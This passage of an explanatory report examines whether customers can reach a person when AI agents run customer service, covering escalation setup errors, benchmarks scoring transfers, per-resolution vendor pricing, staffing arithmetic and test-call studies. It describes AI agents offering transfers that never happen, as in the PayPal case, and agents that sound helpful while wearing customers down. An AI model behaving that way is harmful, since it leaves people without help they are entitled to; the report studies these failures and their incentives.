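Some customers ask plainly for a person and aren't transferred, often because someone skipped a step in the setup. Copilot Studio has a built-in "Escalate" topic that responds to phrases like "talk to agent". But unless the company created its AI agent from Microsoft's own customer service product, the topic only displays a simple message until somebody adds the transfer step, according to Microsoft. Similarly, Vonage, which makes contact-centre software, warns its customers that an Agentforce agent cannot escalate a call unless they assign it the Escalation topic.

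Settings can also differ between channels. Fin's escalation rules now work on phone calls, but rules created before 20 October 2026 cover only chat and email until someone adds voice. A company might reasonably believe that it sends every billing dispute to a person when it does so only for disputes that arrive by chat or email.

In other cases the AI agent offers a transfer that never happens. Joaquin Orbe, a developer setting up Agentforce, described one on Salesforce's Trailhead forum. The AI agent finished its task and asked whether it could transfer the user. When the user answered "yes" or "ok", nothing happened, although typing "escalate" worked. Another forum member blamed a trigger that recognised explicit keywords but not simple agreement. This is one report from someone still building the system, so it can't show how common the fault is. But a customer would see much the same thing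 as Amy Pollick did in the PayPal loop.

Fin has a sensible defence against this kind of loop. If a second offer would immediately follow the first, Fin skips it and transfers the customer.

Failures of this sort may not appear in a company's reports. Copilot Studio marks a session as "escalated" when the conversation reaches the transfer step, before a human agent picks it up, so a customer who waits 40 minutes and gives up still counts as an escalation. If a company using Fin has turned off the handover message, customers get no reply when their chat is escalated, and some may leave because they think it has stopped working.

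### How researchers test escalation

Most research on AI agents in customer service measures whether they complete tasks, and escalation is a small part of the test. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used design in which one language model plays the customer and the AI agent has a set of tools and a company policy to follow. The benchmark then compares the company's final database with the state it should be in. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and it succeeded in all eight of eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks.

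A database comparison is a good way to check whether the AI agent issued the right refund. It doesn't test escalation well on its own, because the database can end up the same whether the agent correctly transfers the customer or just refuses the request.

In the later τ²-bench, the AI agent can transfer the customer instead of solving the problem. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, a small model, solved about 53% of the tasks it attempted there. The paper classifies 11 failures from one trial by cause, and only one was a premature transfer, where the agent should have kept troubleshooting. Eleven failures by one small model are weak evidence of how today's best models behave, but they show that a benchmark can penalise an AI agent for giving up too early.

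Other work scores the decision to transfer. *From Transcripts to AI Agents* (2026) uses two measures. "Coverage" is the share of calls that the AI handles without a person, and "rejection accuracy" measures how well it recognises its limits and transfers calls correctly. An AI agent that never transferred anyone would score well on coverage but badly on rejection accuracy. *AutoMetrics* (2025) includes a five-point scale for an airline's AI agent. An agent that never transfers customers when the policy requires it gets the lowest score, and one that gets most cases right but transfers some minor issues unnecessarily gets a three.

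*SCOPE* evaluates whether an AI agent should have transferred a customer to a person and whether it did. Under its policy, the agent should transfer a customer who has raised the same unresolved request at least three times without adding anything new. The test set has 286 support conversations, including 69 in which the agent should have escalated and didn't, and 70 in which it escalated without cause. The paper's program splits the policy into narrow questions for small language models to answer. With GPT-5.4-nano, the program judged 82% of the conversations correctly, compared with 56% when the same model read the policy directly. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the program reached 95%. These figures measure how accurately the program judges conversations, not how well AI agents escalate them, but a program this accurate could check every support conversation a company has.

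The program counts a link as a transfer only if the AI agent presents it as an immediate live chat with a person. Giving out a phone number, an email address or a link to a general support page does not count, because the customer still has to start again somewhere else.

However, "warranted" means only that the policy required the handoff. In one of *SCOPE*'s examples, a customer asks for a refund on a blender that never arrived. The tracking page shows that someone signed for it. The customer explains this and asks again, then checks with everyone at the address and asks a third time. The AI agent logs a report and tells the customer to wait three to five business days. This is correct under the policy, because the news about the signature changed the situation. The second message therefore doesn't count as a repeat, and the customer is one short of the three needed for a handoff.

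High scores can also mislead if the test has a different mix of cases from real life. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, the AI agent's handoffs had precision and recall above 90%, meaning that more than 90% of its transfers were justified and that it caught more than 90% of the cases needing one. Suppose an agent scored exactly 90% on both in a test where half the customers needed a person. It would wrongly transfer 10% of the customers who didn't need one. Among the 10,000 contacts in the earlier example, where only one in ten needs a person, it would transfer 900 customers correctly and 900 unnecessarily, so its precision would drop to 50%.

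*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, gets closer to what a caller experiences. When the AI agent offers a transfer, the simulated caller accepts and stays on the line until the agent says that the transfer is happening, with words such as "I'm connecting you now". The caller then hangs up, so the test doesn't check whether anybody answers.

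## Why might a company let the path to a person decay?

Whether anybody answers after a handoff depends on how many human agents the company pays for. A conversation with a person costs the company several times as much as one with an AI agent, while a customer who gives up costs it almost nothing, at least at first. The path can therefore decay without any manager deciding to close it, as each department meets its own budget or target.

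### What a contact costs

Gartner's *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024) puts the median cost of a contact at $1.84 for self-service and $13.50 for phone, chat and email support from a person. Asplund's investor research, *AI support agents vs help desk SaaS*, gives a similar gap for newer AI agents, which cost about $1.50 per resolution compared with about $15 for a person.

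When an AI agent passes a customer to a person, the company pays for both conversations. Suppose an AI conversation costs $1.50 and a human one $13.50, and 100 customers get in touch. Serving them all with people would cost $1,350. If the AI agent solves 60 cases and passes 40 to people, the total is $690. If half of those 40 give up before they reach anyone, it drops to $420. Of the $930 saved, $660 comes from using the AI agent and $270 comes from 20 customers giving up without getting help.

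The cost gap between AI and human support may narrow. Gartner (2026) predicts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, more than many offshore human agents cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, vendors to stop subsidising prices, and companies to use AI for more complex work. Call Centre Helper's *Gartner GenAI Cost Forecast Sparks Industry Pushback* points out that this contradicts many of Gartner's earlier predictions. Even at $3, an AI resolution would cost less than a quarter of the 2024 median for a contact with a person, so the forecast matters mainly to companies that already use cheap offshore labour.

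### Containment and resolution

Many companies judge an AI agent by its containment rate, which is easier to calculate than its resolution rate because the software records whether it transferred a chat.

Suppose an AI agent handles 1,000 chats in a day. It solves 600 problems, 200 customers abandon the chat without a solution, and it transfers the other 200 to a person. Its containment rate is 80%, but its resolution rate is 60%.

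Now suppose the company makes the transfer option harder to find, and 100 of the 200 customers who would have used it give up. Containment rises to 90%, although the AI agent has solved no more problems. The company also saves $1,350 a day, at $13.50 a contact. A manager with a target of 85% could reach it by improving the AI agent until it solves 50 more cases, or by discouraging 50 people from asking for help. Discouraging people is quicker, and the manager may not realise it is happening.

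Twilio's *Why 78% of customers try to bypass your AI agent* reports that business leaders estimate AI agents handle around half of customer service interactions and expect the share to reach 63% by 2027. It also reports that 63% of consumers wanted an easy way to reach a person at any time, but only 47% of companies offered one. Twilio sells handoff software, so it has a reason to draw attention to this gap. Still, once a company has built a forecast like 63% by 2027 into its staffing budget, somebody has to explain the cost of every transfer above the plan.

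### What vendors charge for

Vendors increasingly charge for each case their AI agent resolves. In principle, this gives them a reason to solve problems rather than just hold conversations. Salesforce originally charged $2 per conversation, then added an option to pay $0.10 per action (Salesforce, 2025). Since July 2026 it has also offered a "Help Agent" at $2 per resolution, according to CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing*. The older plans remain available, as Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* shows.

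Customers who leave without saying whether they got help are difficult to classify. Some got what they came for and others gave up, and the contract has to specify which of these cases count as resolved.

Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that Fin, its AI agent, resolves. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's explanation of its terms, distinguishes confirmed resolutions, in which the customer says something like "that helped", from assumed ones, in which the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more. Intercom charges for both, even if the customer left because the answer was frustrating. It doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and escalates, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. It normally doesn't charge when a customer asks for a person, either. But if the company has Fin collect information before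 the transfer and the customer stops replying at that point, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

Salesforce's rules are similar. Prasad Raje, a Salesforce product executive, explained them to Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. A conversation counts as resolved if it has at least two turns, the customer's final feedback is not explicitly negative, and the customer either finishes without escalating to a person or gives explicitly positive feedback. If the customer stops replying, the conversation counts as resolved after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone. Salesforce advertises that there is no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", but under these rules that is true only if the customer gives negative feedback, asks for a person or leaves almost immediately. When asked about customers who close the tab and go to a competitor,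 Raje said that Salesforce cannot see why they left.

Zendesk, another maker of support software, tries to tell the two kinds of silence apart by waiting 72 hours and then having a language model read the conversation. If the model judges that the AI agent solved the problem, the case is a "verified resolution" and Zendesk charges for it. Otherwise it is a "contained resolution", which is free. Zendesk gives its prices only through its sales staff, but Goel, who runs a competing vendor, puts the price at $1.50 in *Zendesk AI Pricing Per Resolution* (2026).

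Here is what the 1,000 chats would cost under each contract. The calculation assumes that the 200 customers who gave up had received an answer, exchanged at least two turns and left without comment, and that Zendesk's check makes no mistakes.

| Product | Price | Chats charged as resolved | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom Fin | $0.99 | 800 | $792 |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2.00 | 800 | $1,600 |
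| Zendesk | $1.50 (Goel) | 600 | $900 |

Under the first two contracts, both the vendor and the company do better in the short run if a customer silently gives up than if the customer insists on a person. The vendor is paid for the abandoned chat but earns nothing if a person takes over, and the company pays $0.99 or $2, far less than a human agent would cost. If Zendesk's check works, it removes the vendor's incentive, but the company still saves the cost of a human agent. Info-Tech Research Group, an analyst firm, considers the "verified" claim impossible to check without a tool that scores every conversation, which Zendesk was still preparing to release.

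Since 12 March 2026, Intercom has also charged $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that a client company designed to end with a person, such as collecting the details of a disputed transaction for the billing team. Intercom now earns as much from that handoff as from a resolution, but it still earns nothing when a customer simply asks for a human agent.

Zendesk's billing became stricter than its reporting. Its headline "automated resolution rate" used to include only verified cases, but since 18 May it has also included contained ones, according to *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). In the example, the rate would have risen from 60% to 80% overnight with no change in service. Zendesk warned companies about the increase and shows the two categories separately in its dashboard, so a careful manager can still find the 60%. But a director who sees only the headline rate may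 conclude that the company needs fewer people.

Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts that buyers and vendors will haggle over what counts as a solved case. Both have reason to argue about cases the buyer paid for and the AI agent didn't solve, but the customers who gave up aren't part of that negotiation.

### How many people the remaining cases need

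A company that fully intends to keep its escalation path can still ruin it by getting the staffing wrong.

Suppose 1,000 customers an hour call a company and each call takes six minutes. That is 6,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 100 agents busy. The company needs more than 100, because calls arrive unevenly and agents can't use a quiet spell to answer calls that haven't come yet. A common rule of thumb in queueing theory is to add the square root of the load, which gives 100 + 10 = 110 agents. Under standard assumptions, a little over one caller in five then has to wait.

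The company now introduces an AI agent that handles 80% of the contacts. The remaining 200 an hour are harder and take ten minutes each, so they create 2,000 minutes of work an hour, enough for 33.3 agents. Adding the square root of that number, about 5.8, gives a team of about 39, so the company can cut its staff by roughly 65%.

But a manager might assume that 80% fewer contacts require 80% fewer people, and keep only 22. At ten minutes a contact, 22 agents can serve 132 customers an hour. If 200 call, the other 68, about a third, cannot get through. If nobody hung up, someone who called after one hour would wait about half an hour, and someone who called after two hours about an hour. In practice people hang up, which stops the queue from growing indefinitely. The manager then sees an always-busy team and a long but stable queue, and may not notice how many customers have hung up.

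Small teams need proportionally more slack because chance affects them more. When customers call independently, the number of agents needed at any moment typically varies by about the square root of the average. If calls keep 100 agents busy on average, that variation is about 10 agents, or 10%, but if they keep four busy, it is about two, or 50%. A large team can absorb a few unusually long calls because other agents are finishing theirs, but three at once can leave a team of six unable to keep up.

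| Contacts per hour for people | Minutes each | Load (agents) | Agents needed | Extra over load | Time spent busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 100 | 110 | 10% | 91% |
| 200 | 10 | 33.3 | 39 | 17% | 85% |
| 20 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 50% | 67% |

As automation improves, the remaining human agents spend more of their time waiting for calls, as the last column shows. This looks like waste, so a manager may be tempted to cut the team. Cutting it from 39 to 37 would keep it about as busy as the original 110, but around two callers in five would have to wait instead of one in five. It would be better to give the agents other work they can drop when a call comes in.

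Demand may also rise after the cuts. Gartner predicts that laws on access to a person will increase the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028, and warns of long waits at companies that don't keep enough staff. In the example, 30% more contacts would require about 50 agents instead of 39.

### Chatbots as gatekeepers

Researchers who study service operations describe a chatbot as a gatekeeper, a first stage that resolves some requests and sends the rest to an expert. Their work suggests that a company can save money by making the expert easier to reach.

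*Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) begins with a survey of 400 people about a recent experience with customer service. Of those who used a chatbot, 77–79% had waited less than a minute, compared with 24–33% of those who dealt with a person. But chatbots had resolved only 34–42% of requests, compared with 79–87% for human agents. Respondents were recalling their own cases and may have taken harder problems to human agents, in which case the difference in ability is even larger.

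The researchers then ran an online experiment with 597 participants whose answers passed their checks. Participants chose repeatedly between two channels. One had a queue but was certain to provide a solution. The other had no queue but had a known chance of failing, in which case they would have to queue for a second stage. They had to sit through three of their choices in real time, so a bad choice meant a longer wait. Someone who only wanted to finish quickly would have picked the two-stage channel in about 5.5 of every 11 choices. In a version with no labels and no uncertainty about the outcome, participants picked it about 4.4 times. They picked it even less often when the outcome was uncertain. Calling the first stage a chatbot made a significant difference only when the waits were longer.

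People disliked the prospect of being passed on and having to wait again, not chatbots as such. In a preliminary test, participants chose between two channels with the same two stages and the same failure rate, which differed only in whether a person or a chatbot handled the first stage. Of 100 participants, 49 chose the channel that started with a person.

Kagan and colleagues used these choices to estimate staffing costs. If customers the chatbot couldn't help waited 10% less for a person than customers who went straight to the queue, more people would try the chatbot first, and staffing costs would fall by as much as 11.5–14.7%, depending on how often the chatbot succeeded. Also telling customers about waiting times and what the chatbot could do raised the saving to as much as 19.7%. The estimates come from a model based on waits of seconds or minutes in an experiment, so a real call centre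 shouldn't expect those percentages. Still, customers are more willing to try a chatbot when they know it won't keep them from reaching a person. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the published version of the study, adds that companies that ignore customers' reluctance to use chatbots can choose the wrong staffing levels and raise their costs.

Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, ask how a company should combine chatbots and people. They interviewed managers and engineers at BlackBeltHelp, which runs support for colleges and universities, and found that at least one of its clients used only a chatbot. In their mathematical model, a human agent who hasn't solved a problem can try again, transfer the customer with an introduction, or transfer them without one. The best choice depends on how many attempts the agent has made and how busy everybody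 is. Adding a chatbot can make it worthwhile for human agents to serve each customer better, and it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of agents the company should employ.

Both models depend on customers having a choice. In the second model, the company earns revenue from each request it resolves, and customers can see the quality of the service and stay away if it is poor. A company that sends everyone through its AI agent doesn't have to make it attractive. And resolving a refund request in the customer's favour costs the company money.

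### Friction that saves refunds

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for excessive or unjustified friction that costs people time or money and may keep them from something they are entitled to. Dukes and Zhu use a mathematical model to show why a company might want sludge. When customers have to get past the first tier of support for a larger payout, some decide it isn't worth the trouble.

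Suppose a company owes 60 customers $20 each, 30 customers $50 each and 10 customers $200 each, a total of $4,700. If each customer would pay $30 to avoid the time and annoyance of escalating, the 60 owed $20 give up and the company pays $3,500. If the company doubles the hassle, the 30 owed $50 also give up, and it pays $2,000.

Friction also has a legitimate use in discouraging false claims. Someone lying about a broken laptop is less likely to bring it to the shop. But friction also makes honest customers with little time give up. *Why is customer service so bad?* notes evidence that women, African Americans and Latinos may face more hassle from customer service. If they do, a tiered system would pay them less on average.

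An AI agent could make this kind of friction cheaper. When a first-level employee spends ten minutes refusing a refund, the company pays for those ten minutes, whereas an AI agent can repeat the refusal for a few cents. Hold music was already cheap, but an AI agent can also sound helpful without resolving the customer's problem.

A change to a US government website provides unusually good evidence of how much friction suppresses complaints. On 22 October 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, replaced its online complaint form with an easier one without announcing the change beforehand. In *Hassle Costs and Consumers' Voice* (2023), FTC economists Grosz and Raval compared complaints in the 60 days before and after. Online complaints rose by about 40%, while complaints by phone, where nothing had changed, did not rise significantly. The number of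 visitors to the site didn't change either, but more of those who started a complaint finished it. A simpler version of the analysis gives an increase of 28%, so it is clear that complaints rose, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

The easier form attracted somewhat less serious cases. On desktop computers, the share of people who reported losing money fell by 2.6 percentage points. If the form didn't change who else complained, the additional complainants were about nine points less likely to have lost money. The harder form had therefore screened out some minor cases, but it had also stopped people with real losses. The largest increases were among people aged 70 and over.

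The sums at stake can be large. Public Citizen's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database yields payout of $1,470* reprints the abstract of a study of nearly two million complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. Consumers with more income and education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund and to claim fraud. Letting customers reach a person only if they push for it would probably favour the same group.

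These studies show that a company can avoid paying a claim without refusing it. They cover call centres and complaints to government agencies, and they don't show that companies set up AI agents to wear customers down.

### Why a company might keep the path anyway

Most customers with simple questions benefit from automation because they get an answer without waiting. Taobao customers rated chats with the AI agent lower than chats with people. For the chats the agent finished alone, Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to its style of communication rather than to worse solutions. A company can provide fast automated answers and use the savings to pay for a good escalation path.

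Losing customers is also expensive. In the staffing example, the company kept 22 agents when it needed 39. If an agent costs $30 an hour, the company saves $510 an hour and fails 68 callers in that time, so it saves $7.50 per failed caller. If a lost customer would have brought $150 in future profit, the cut loses money if more than one in 20 of those callers leaves because of it.

Support is a small expense for most companies. Gartner found that the median company spends 0.7% of revenue on support. Halving that would save 0.35% of revenue. A company that makes 35 cents of profit on each additional dollar of sales would lose the whole saving if its sales fell by 1%.

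Gartner warns companies not to turn chatbots into "containment traps", because customers who have had trouble reaching a person are more likely to choose another channel next time. This can raise the company's costs by sending simple questions back to human agents.

Finally, as AI improves, fewer customers need a person. Intercom reports that Fin's average resolution rate has risen every month and reached 67% across more than 7,000 teams. Salesforce earlier reported a rate of 63% on its own help site and now reports 70%, across 4.3 million inquiries. The vendors' definitions inflate such figures, since Intercom's includes customers who left without comment, but if the definition stays the same, a steady rise probably reflects real improvement. If an AI agent goes from solving 60% of cases to solving 70%, a quarter fewer customers need a person.

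Once AI handles frontline support, the customers who still need a person will have rarer and harder problems, and a smaller team to help them. The company would gain less by cutting that team, but fewer customers would notice.

### Where the incentive to keep it is weak

The risk of losing customers discourages a company from cutting service only if those customers can leave. *Why is customer service so bad?* reports that Americans were most frustrated with airlines and with internet, cable and telephone providers, where many customers have few alternatives. United Airlines lost no noticeable market share after a video of a passenger being dragged off a plane spread in 2017. According to RetailWire, Zhu told the Minneapolis Star Tribune that companies fighting for market share often prioritize service, and suspected that even Amazon might cut back on service if it faced less competition.

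Customers can also be captive for a short time. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, quotes a New Yorker who had to yell at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message. If there was a problem with the insurance or the dosage, the alternatives to phoning were to go in person or do without the prescription. Such a customer may eventually switch pharmacies, but needs the medicine before then.

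Competition is a weak safeguard against rare problems because few people think about them when they choose a company. *Buy Baits and Consumer Sophistication* (Rodemeier, 2025) studied a similar oversight at a large online retailer that offered rebates customers had to claim. The 2021 version of the paper describes experiments with more than 600,000 consumers. People bought more when the retailer promised to remind them to claim the rebate, but they didn't buy less when it made the rebate harder to claim. Rodemeier estimates that customers underestimated the hassle by €20 each. If shoppers overlook the effort of claiming a rebate they are about to use, they are unlikely to investigate how a bank handles a mistaken account closure.

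The number of customers lost is also too small to alarm the company. If one customer in 1,000 has such a problem in a year, and half of them leave in anger, the company loses 0.05% of its customers.

A user of a free service often brings in less money than one conversation with a human agent costs. If a free email account earns its provider $10 a year from advertising, a single $13.50 contact uses up more than a year's revenue, even when the user is locked out of ten years of correspondence. The provider can still justify a good way to reach a person if the user might otherwise persuade friends to leave or might later buy something. But if it suspended the account because it suspects fraud, it may not want the user back at all, and a user suspended by mistake will be just as unable to reach a person.

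## Can customers reach a person in practice?

No one seems to publish a general figure for how often customers who need a person reach one. The evidence comes from opinion surveys, complaint records, organisations' own logs, and test contacts, in which somebody poses as a customer and notes what happens. The results can differ widely even for the same service. On one American phone line in June 2025, the average wait for a person was 13, 65 or 102 minutes, depending on who measured it and which calls they included.

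### What surveys can show

Most surveys on this subject measure demand for human support. In a Gartner survey, 87% of customers called access to a person essential, and those unwilling to use AI most often said that being able to switch to a human agent might change their mind. These answers matter to a manager deciding whether to keep an escalation path, but they don't show whether customers can reach a person, because people would probably call access essential however easy or hard it was to get.

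Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* reports that half of consumers worry that companies' use of AI will keep them from reaching a person. They may be right, but the figure doesn't measure how many have already tried to reach one and failed.

Parloa, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, commissioned a poll of 1,001 US adults. In *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, Tangermann (2026) reports that more than half had tried to get around a chatbot, and that 43.9% of those had yelled "human" or "person" down the phone. The poll shows that people try to reach a person, but not how often they succeed.

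The most useful surveys ask what happened the last time somebody needed help. Japan's Consumer Commission, in the draft report *消費者と事業者の望ましいコミュニケーションの在り方についての調査報告* (2026), cites one by the trade publisher Ric Telecom that included 200 people who had contacted a company through a chatbot:

- 36.5% solved the problem there.
- 26.5% had to use another contact method and solved it that way.
- 25.5% had to use another contact method and still didn't solve it.
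- 9% gave up.

The remaining 2.5% gave some other answer. So 61% needed more than the chatbot, and 43% of those eventually got their problem solved. With only 122 people in that group, the true share whose problem was solved could easily be nine points higher or lower. The other contact method may not have been a person, and people may misremember a bad experience. Still, these were real customers with real problems, unlike those in most of the tests below.

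### What complaints can show

Complaints are good evidence of how an escalation path fails, but poor evidence of how often.

PayPal's AI assistant repeatedly offered to connect Amy Pollick to a person but never did. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* reports that the assistant had said it was still in beta testing, and that Pollick also wrote to PayPal's executive office and got no reply. After Christopher Elliott intervened, PayPal called her and apologised. The company therefore had people who could solve the problem, but Pollick couldn't reach them on her own. This single case can't show how many customers the fault affected.

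The China Consumers Association noted a marked increase in complaints about AI customer service in the first half of 2026, including difficulty reaching a person, according to *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026), a China Daily article on the website of CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. In one case, a woman's smart lock failed and left her family, including a six-month-old baby, outside their home. The after-sales hotline offered only an AI robot, and after about 50 minutes she paid for a locksmith herself.

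In Japan, complaints that consumer centres attributed to the use of AI in customer service rose from 142 in fiscal 2021 to 476 in fiscal 2025, although the last figure covers only about ten months. One caller answered all of an AI system's questions and still couldn't reach the right department. Service may have worsened, but more companies also use AI than in 2021. If four times as many customers now deal with an AI agent, the complaint rate per customer could have fallen.

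Most people with a problem are also missing from the statistics. In another Ric Telecom survey that the Consumer Commission cites, 63.8% of 800 customers said they took no particular action when dissatisfied with a product or service, and only 16.3% had complained to the company. Even fewer would have gone on to a consumer centre.

Appeals for complaints have the opposite problem, because they attract people who had trouble. vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, describes one such appeal in *Verzweifelte Anrufe* ("Desperate Calls", 2024). It asked for reports of banks whose service staff customers couldn't reach, and received 203 responses about 41 providers between June 2023 and May 2024. Customers whose bank answered promptly had no reason to write in, so the count can't show how often customers fail to get through. In a statement to the German parliament, Methmann said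 that complaint figures in general cover only a fraction of consumers' problems and don't show how common those problems are in the population.

### One phone line, three waiting times

An organisation's own logs are often not enough to establish whether customers can reach a person, even though they cover every contact. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, is an example. It is a government agency, but its national phone line has changed in a similar way to those of companies. After it introduced a new phone system in August 2024, the number of calls that automation handled rose from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million. The new system includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions.

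The SSA reported an "average speed of answer" of 13.3 minutes for June 2025. The agency's inspector general found that callers who stayed on hold waited 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). Staff at Senator Elizabeth Warren's office made test calls in June and waited an average of 102 minutes when somebody answered.

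The inspector general of the Social Security Administration (SSA) recalculated the agency's official telephone figures from the underlying data and found them accurate. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) explains how accurate figures can still mislead. When the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the SSA offers to call back, and anyone who accepts the first offer counts as having waited zero minutes.

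Suppose ten people call. Two stay on hold for 65 minutes, and eight accept a callback. If callbacks count as zero wait, the average speed of answer is 2 × 65 / 10 = 13 minutes, even if those eight people wait two hours to be called back.

Most people who call the Social Security Administration (SSA) choose a callback over staying on hold. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, SSA employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who had stayed on hold and returned another 23.8 million. By that September, the official average wait had fallen to seven minutes, but people on hold were waiting 19 minutes and callbacks took about an hour. Waiting for a callback is less tiresome than waiting on hold, but callers can miss the call if they are at work, and the SSA cancelled any callback its staff hadn't made by the end of the day.

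The official average also leaves out people who never got through. About 25 million calls that year ended without service because the caller hung up or missed the callback, the SSA didn't call back, or the lines were full. Employees reached 33.1 million callers, so roughly 57% of attempts to speak with a person succeeded. The share of people who eventually got through was probably higher, because someone who fails twice and then reaches an employee counts as two failures and one success.

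The SSA's satisfaction survey has a similar gap. An average of 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact, but only callers who spoke with an employee could take the survey.

### What 51 test calls found

Warren's staff called the SSA line 51 times over six days. They reached a person on 19 calls, the SSA dropped 23, and the staff gave up on the other nine. Warren's office published the result of each call, so readers can sort the calls by time of day.

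| Time of call | Calls | Reached a person |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 a.m. | 18 | 15 |
| Noon and 1 p.m. | 11 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 p.m. | 22 | 0 |

Every call made at 9 a.m. reached a person, after 49 to 83 minutes, but a tester who called only in the afternoon might have concluded that customers couldn't reach a person at all.

Warren, a Democrat, was trying to show that the SSA's commissioner had misled the public, so her office had a political interest in the result. But the agency's own data also showed long waits, and anyone can check the office's arithmetic using the published table. The bigger limitation is the age of the result, because in July 2025 the SSA made about 1,000 field office employees available each day to help answer the national line, and the official average wait fell from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes within a month.

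Quicker answers don't guarantee help, as a respondent from Vermont pointed out in *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), a survey of people who represent claimants.

The Senior Citizens League's *Social Security Announces Service Improvements, But Questions Remain* describes a much weaker check, a one-question poll on the group's website that 48 recent callers answered. Visitors to an advocacy group's website aren't a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

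### Seoul's check of subscription services

The Seoul city government's Electronic Commerce Center independently checked the mobile apps of 19 subscription services for shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing, laundry, and video and music streaming, and the city published the results in June 2026. Son (2026), in *42% of subscription services lack phone support*, reports that eight of the 19 had no phone support. At the others, finding the number or reaching an agent took an average of 4.8 steps. One-on-one chat took 5.6 steps. Some foreign platforms made users move between web pages and log in again.

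In a separate survey by the centre, 46.5% of people who had recently had trouble with an online purchase preferred the phone, 35.8% preferred one-on-one chat, and 4.1% preferred an AI chatbot. A service without a phone line can therefore still offer many customers the channel they prefer, if a person answers the chat.

The Seoul check deserves more weight than a vendor's study because the city sells no support software and looked at services that ordinary people use. But the check was small, and one service more or less would change the 42% by five points. It also mainly measured how hard it was to find the route to a person, and a customer who completed all 4.8 steps could still wait an hour.

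### Parloa's test of large companies

The largest recent test comes from Parloa (2026). Early in the year, its software examined more than 10,000 company websites, including those of the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed companies. It then carried out nearly 4,000 "secret shopper" contacts at more than 800 companies in 27 industries, mostly banking, insurance, travel, retail and health care. The main results were:

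- 43.3% of the websites showed neither a phone number nor a chat option.
- 8.9% of chatbot conversations resolved the problem.
- 10.1% of attempts to get from a chatbot to a person succeeded.

These percentages have different denominators. The 43.3% is a share of the 10,000 websites, not of the 800 companies that Parloa contacted. The 10.1% is a share only of attempts to reach a person, and Parloa's summaries don't give the number of attempts.

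Parloa's press release, *Where Have All the Hotlines Gone?* (2026), misdescribes two figures. It says 54.1% offered a phone number and 28.9% offered chat "among those that did" show a contact option. Every website in that group must offer at least one of the two, yet the shares add up to only 83%. They make sense as shares of all the websites, in which case 56.7% offered at least one option and about 26% offered both. Williams (2026), in *Parloa study finds big firms make customer contact hard*, repeated the press release's version.

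The 43.3% figure probably overstates the problem for consumers. Many of the world's largest companies sell mainly to other businesses, and a mining company without a chat window isn't avoiding its customers. Other companies may show their contact details only after a customer logs in. Nearly 95% of chat windows appeared only on the homepage, which is stronger evidence of a problem because customers who need help are likely to go to the support pages.

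Chance is unlikely to explain Parloa's 10.1% figure. Even if Parloa made only 400 attempts, the margin of error would be about three points in either direction. But there are better reasons than sampling error to doubt that real customers fail to reach a person nine times out of ten.

The testers were AI agents. In the phone part of the study, touch-tone menus and identity checks blocked Parloa's voice agents, so its researchers mapped more than 100 phone systems instead. Similar obstacles could have affected the chats, since a company might sensibly refuse to connect a "customer" who has no order number or can't prove who they are, whereas a real customer could log in. The results would also depend on how many of the chats took place during support hours, a figure the summaries don't include.

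Parloa also found signs of a modern language model in only 7.5% of the chatbots it could classify. The rest ran mainly on fixed rules. The test is therefore better evidence about older chatbots than about what happens once an AI agent takes over frontline support. A newer AI agent might recognise a request for a person more reliably, or be better at keeping the customer talking to it instead.

Parloa sells AI agents, so it benefits from evidence that existing systems work badly. Its marketing chief, Latane Conant, said the company began with the hypothesis that businesses treat service as a cost, and that the data confirmed it. The numbers may still be accurate, but they would be more convincing if someone else repeated the test with human testers and real accounts. The study is good evidence that transfers from chatbots often fail at large companies, though its estimate of the exact rate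 is much less reliable.

The phone results depend less on how a company treats AI callers. Callers typically had to go through three or four menu levels to reach a person, some waits were longer than 90 minutes, and most systems didn't offer a callback or information about the queue.

Journalists also run smaller tests. For *The 5 fastest ways to get past AI customer service chatbots*, Caswell (2026) tried popular tricks on companies such as Amazon, Walmart and AT&T. Such a test can give a stuck customer something to type, but it provides little evidence of how often people get through, because most customers don't arrive with a list of tricks.

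### Who is most affected

A company's average can look tolerable even when some customers usually fail to reach a person. Suppose 90% of customers reach a person 80% of the time, and the other 10% do so only 30% of the time. The overall rate is 75%.

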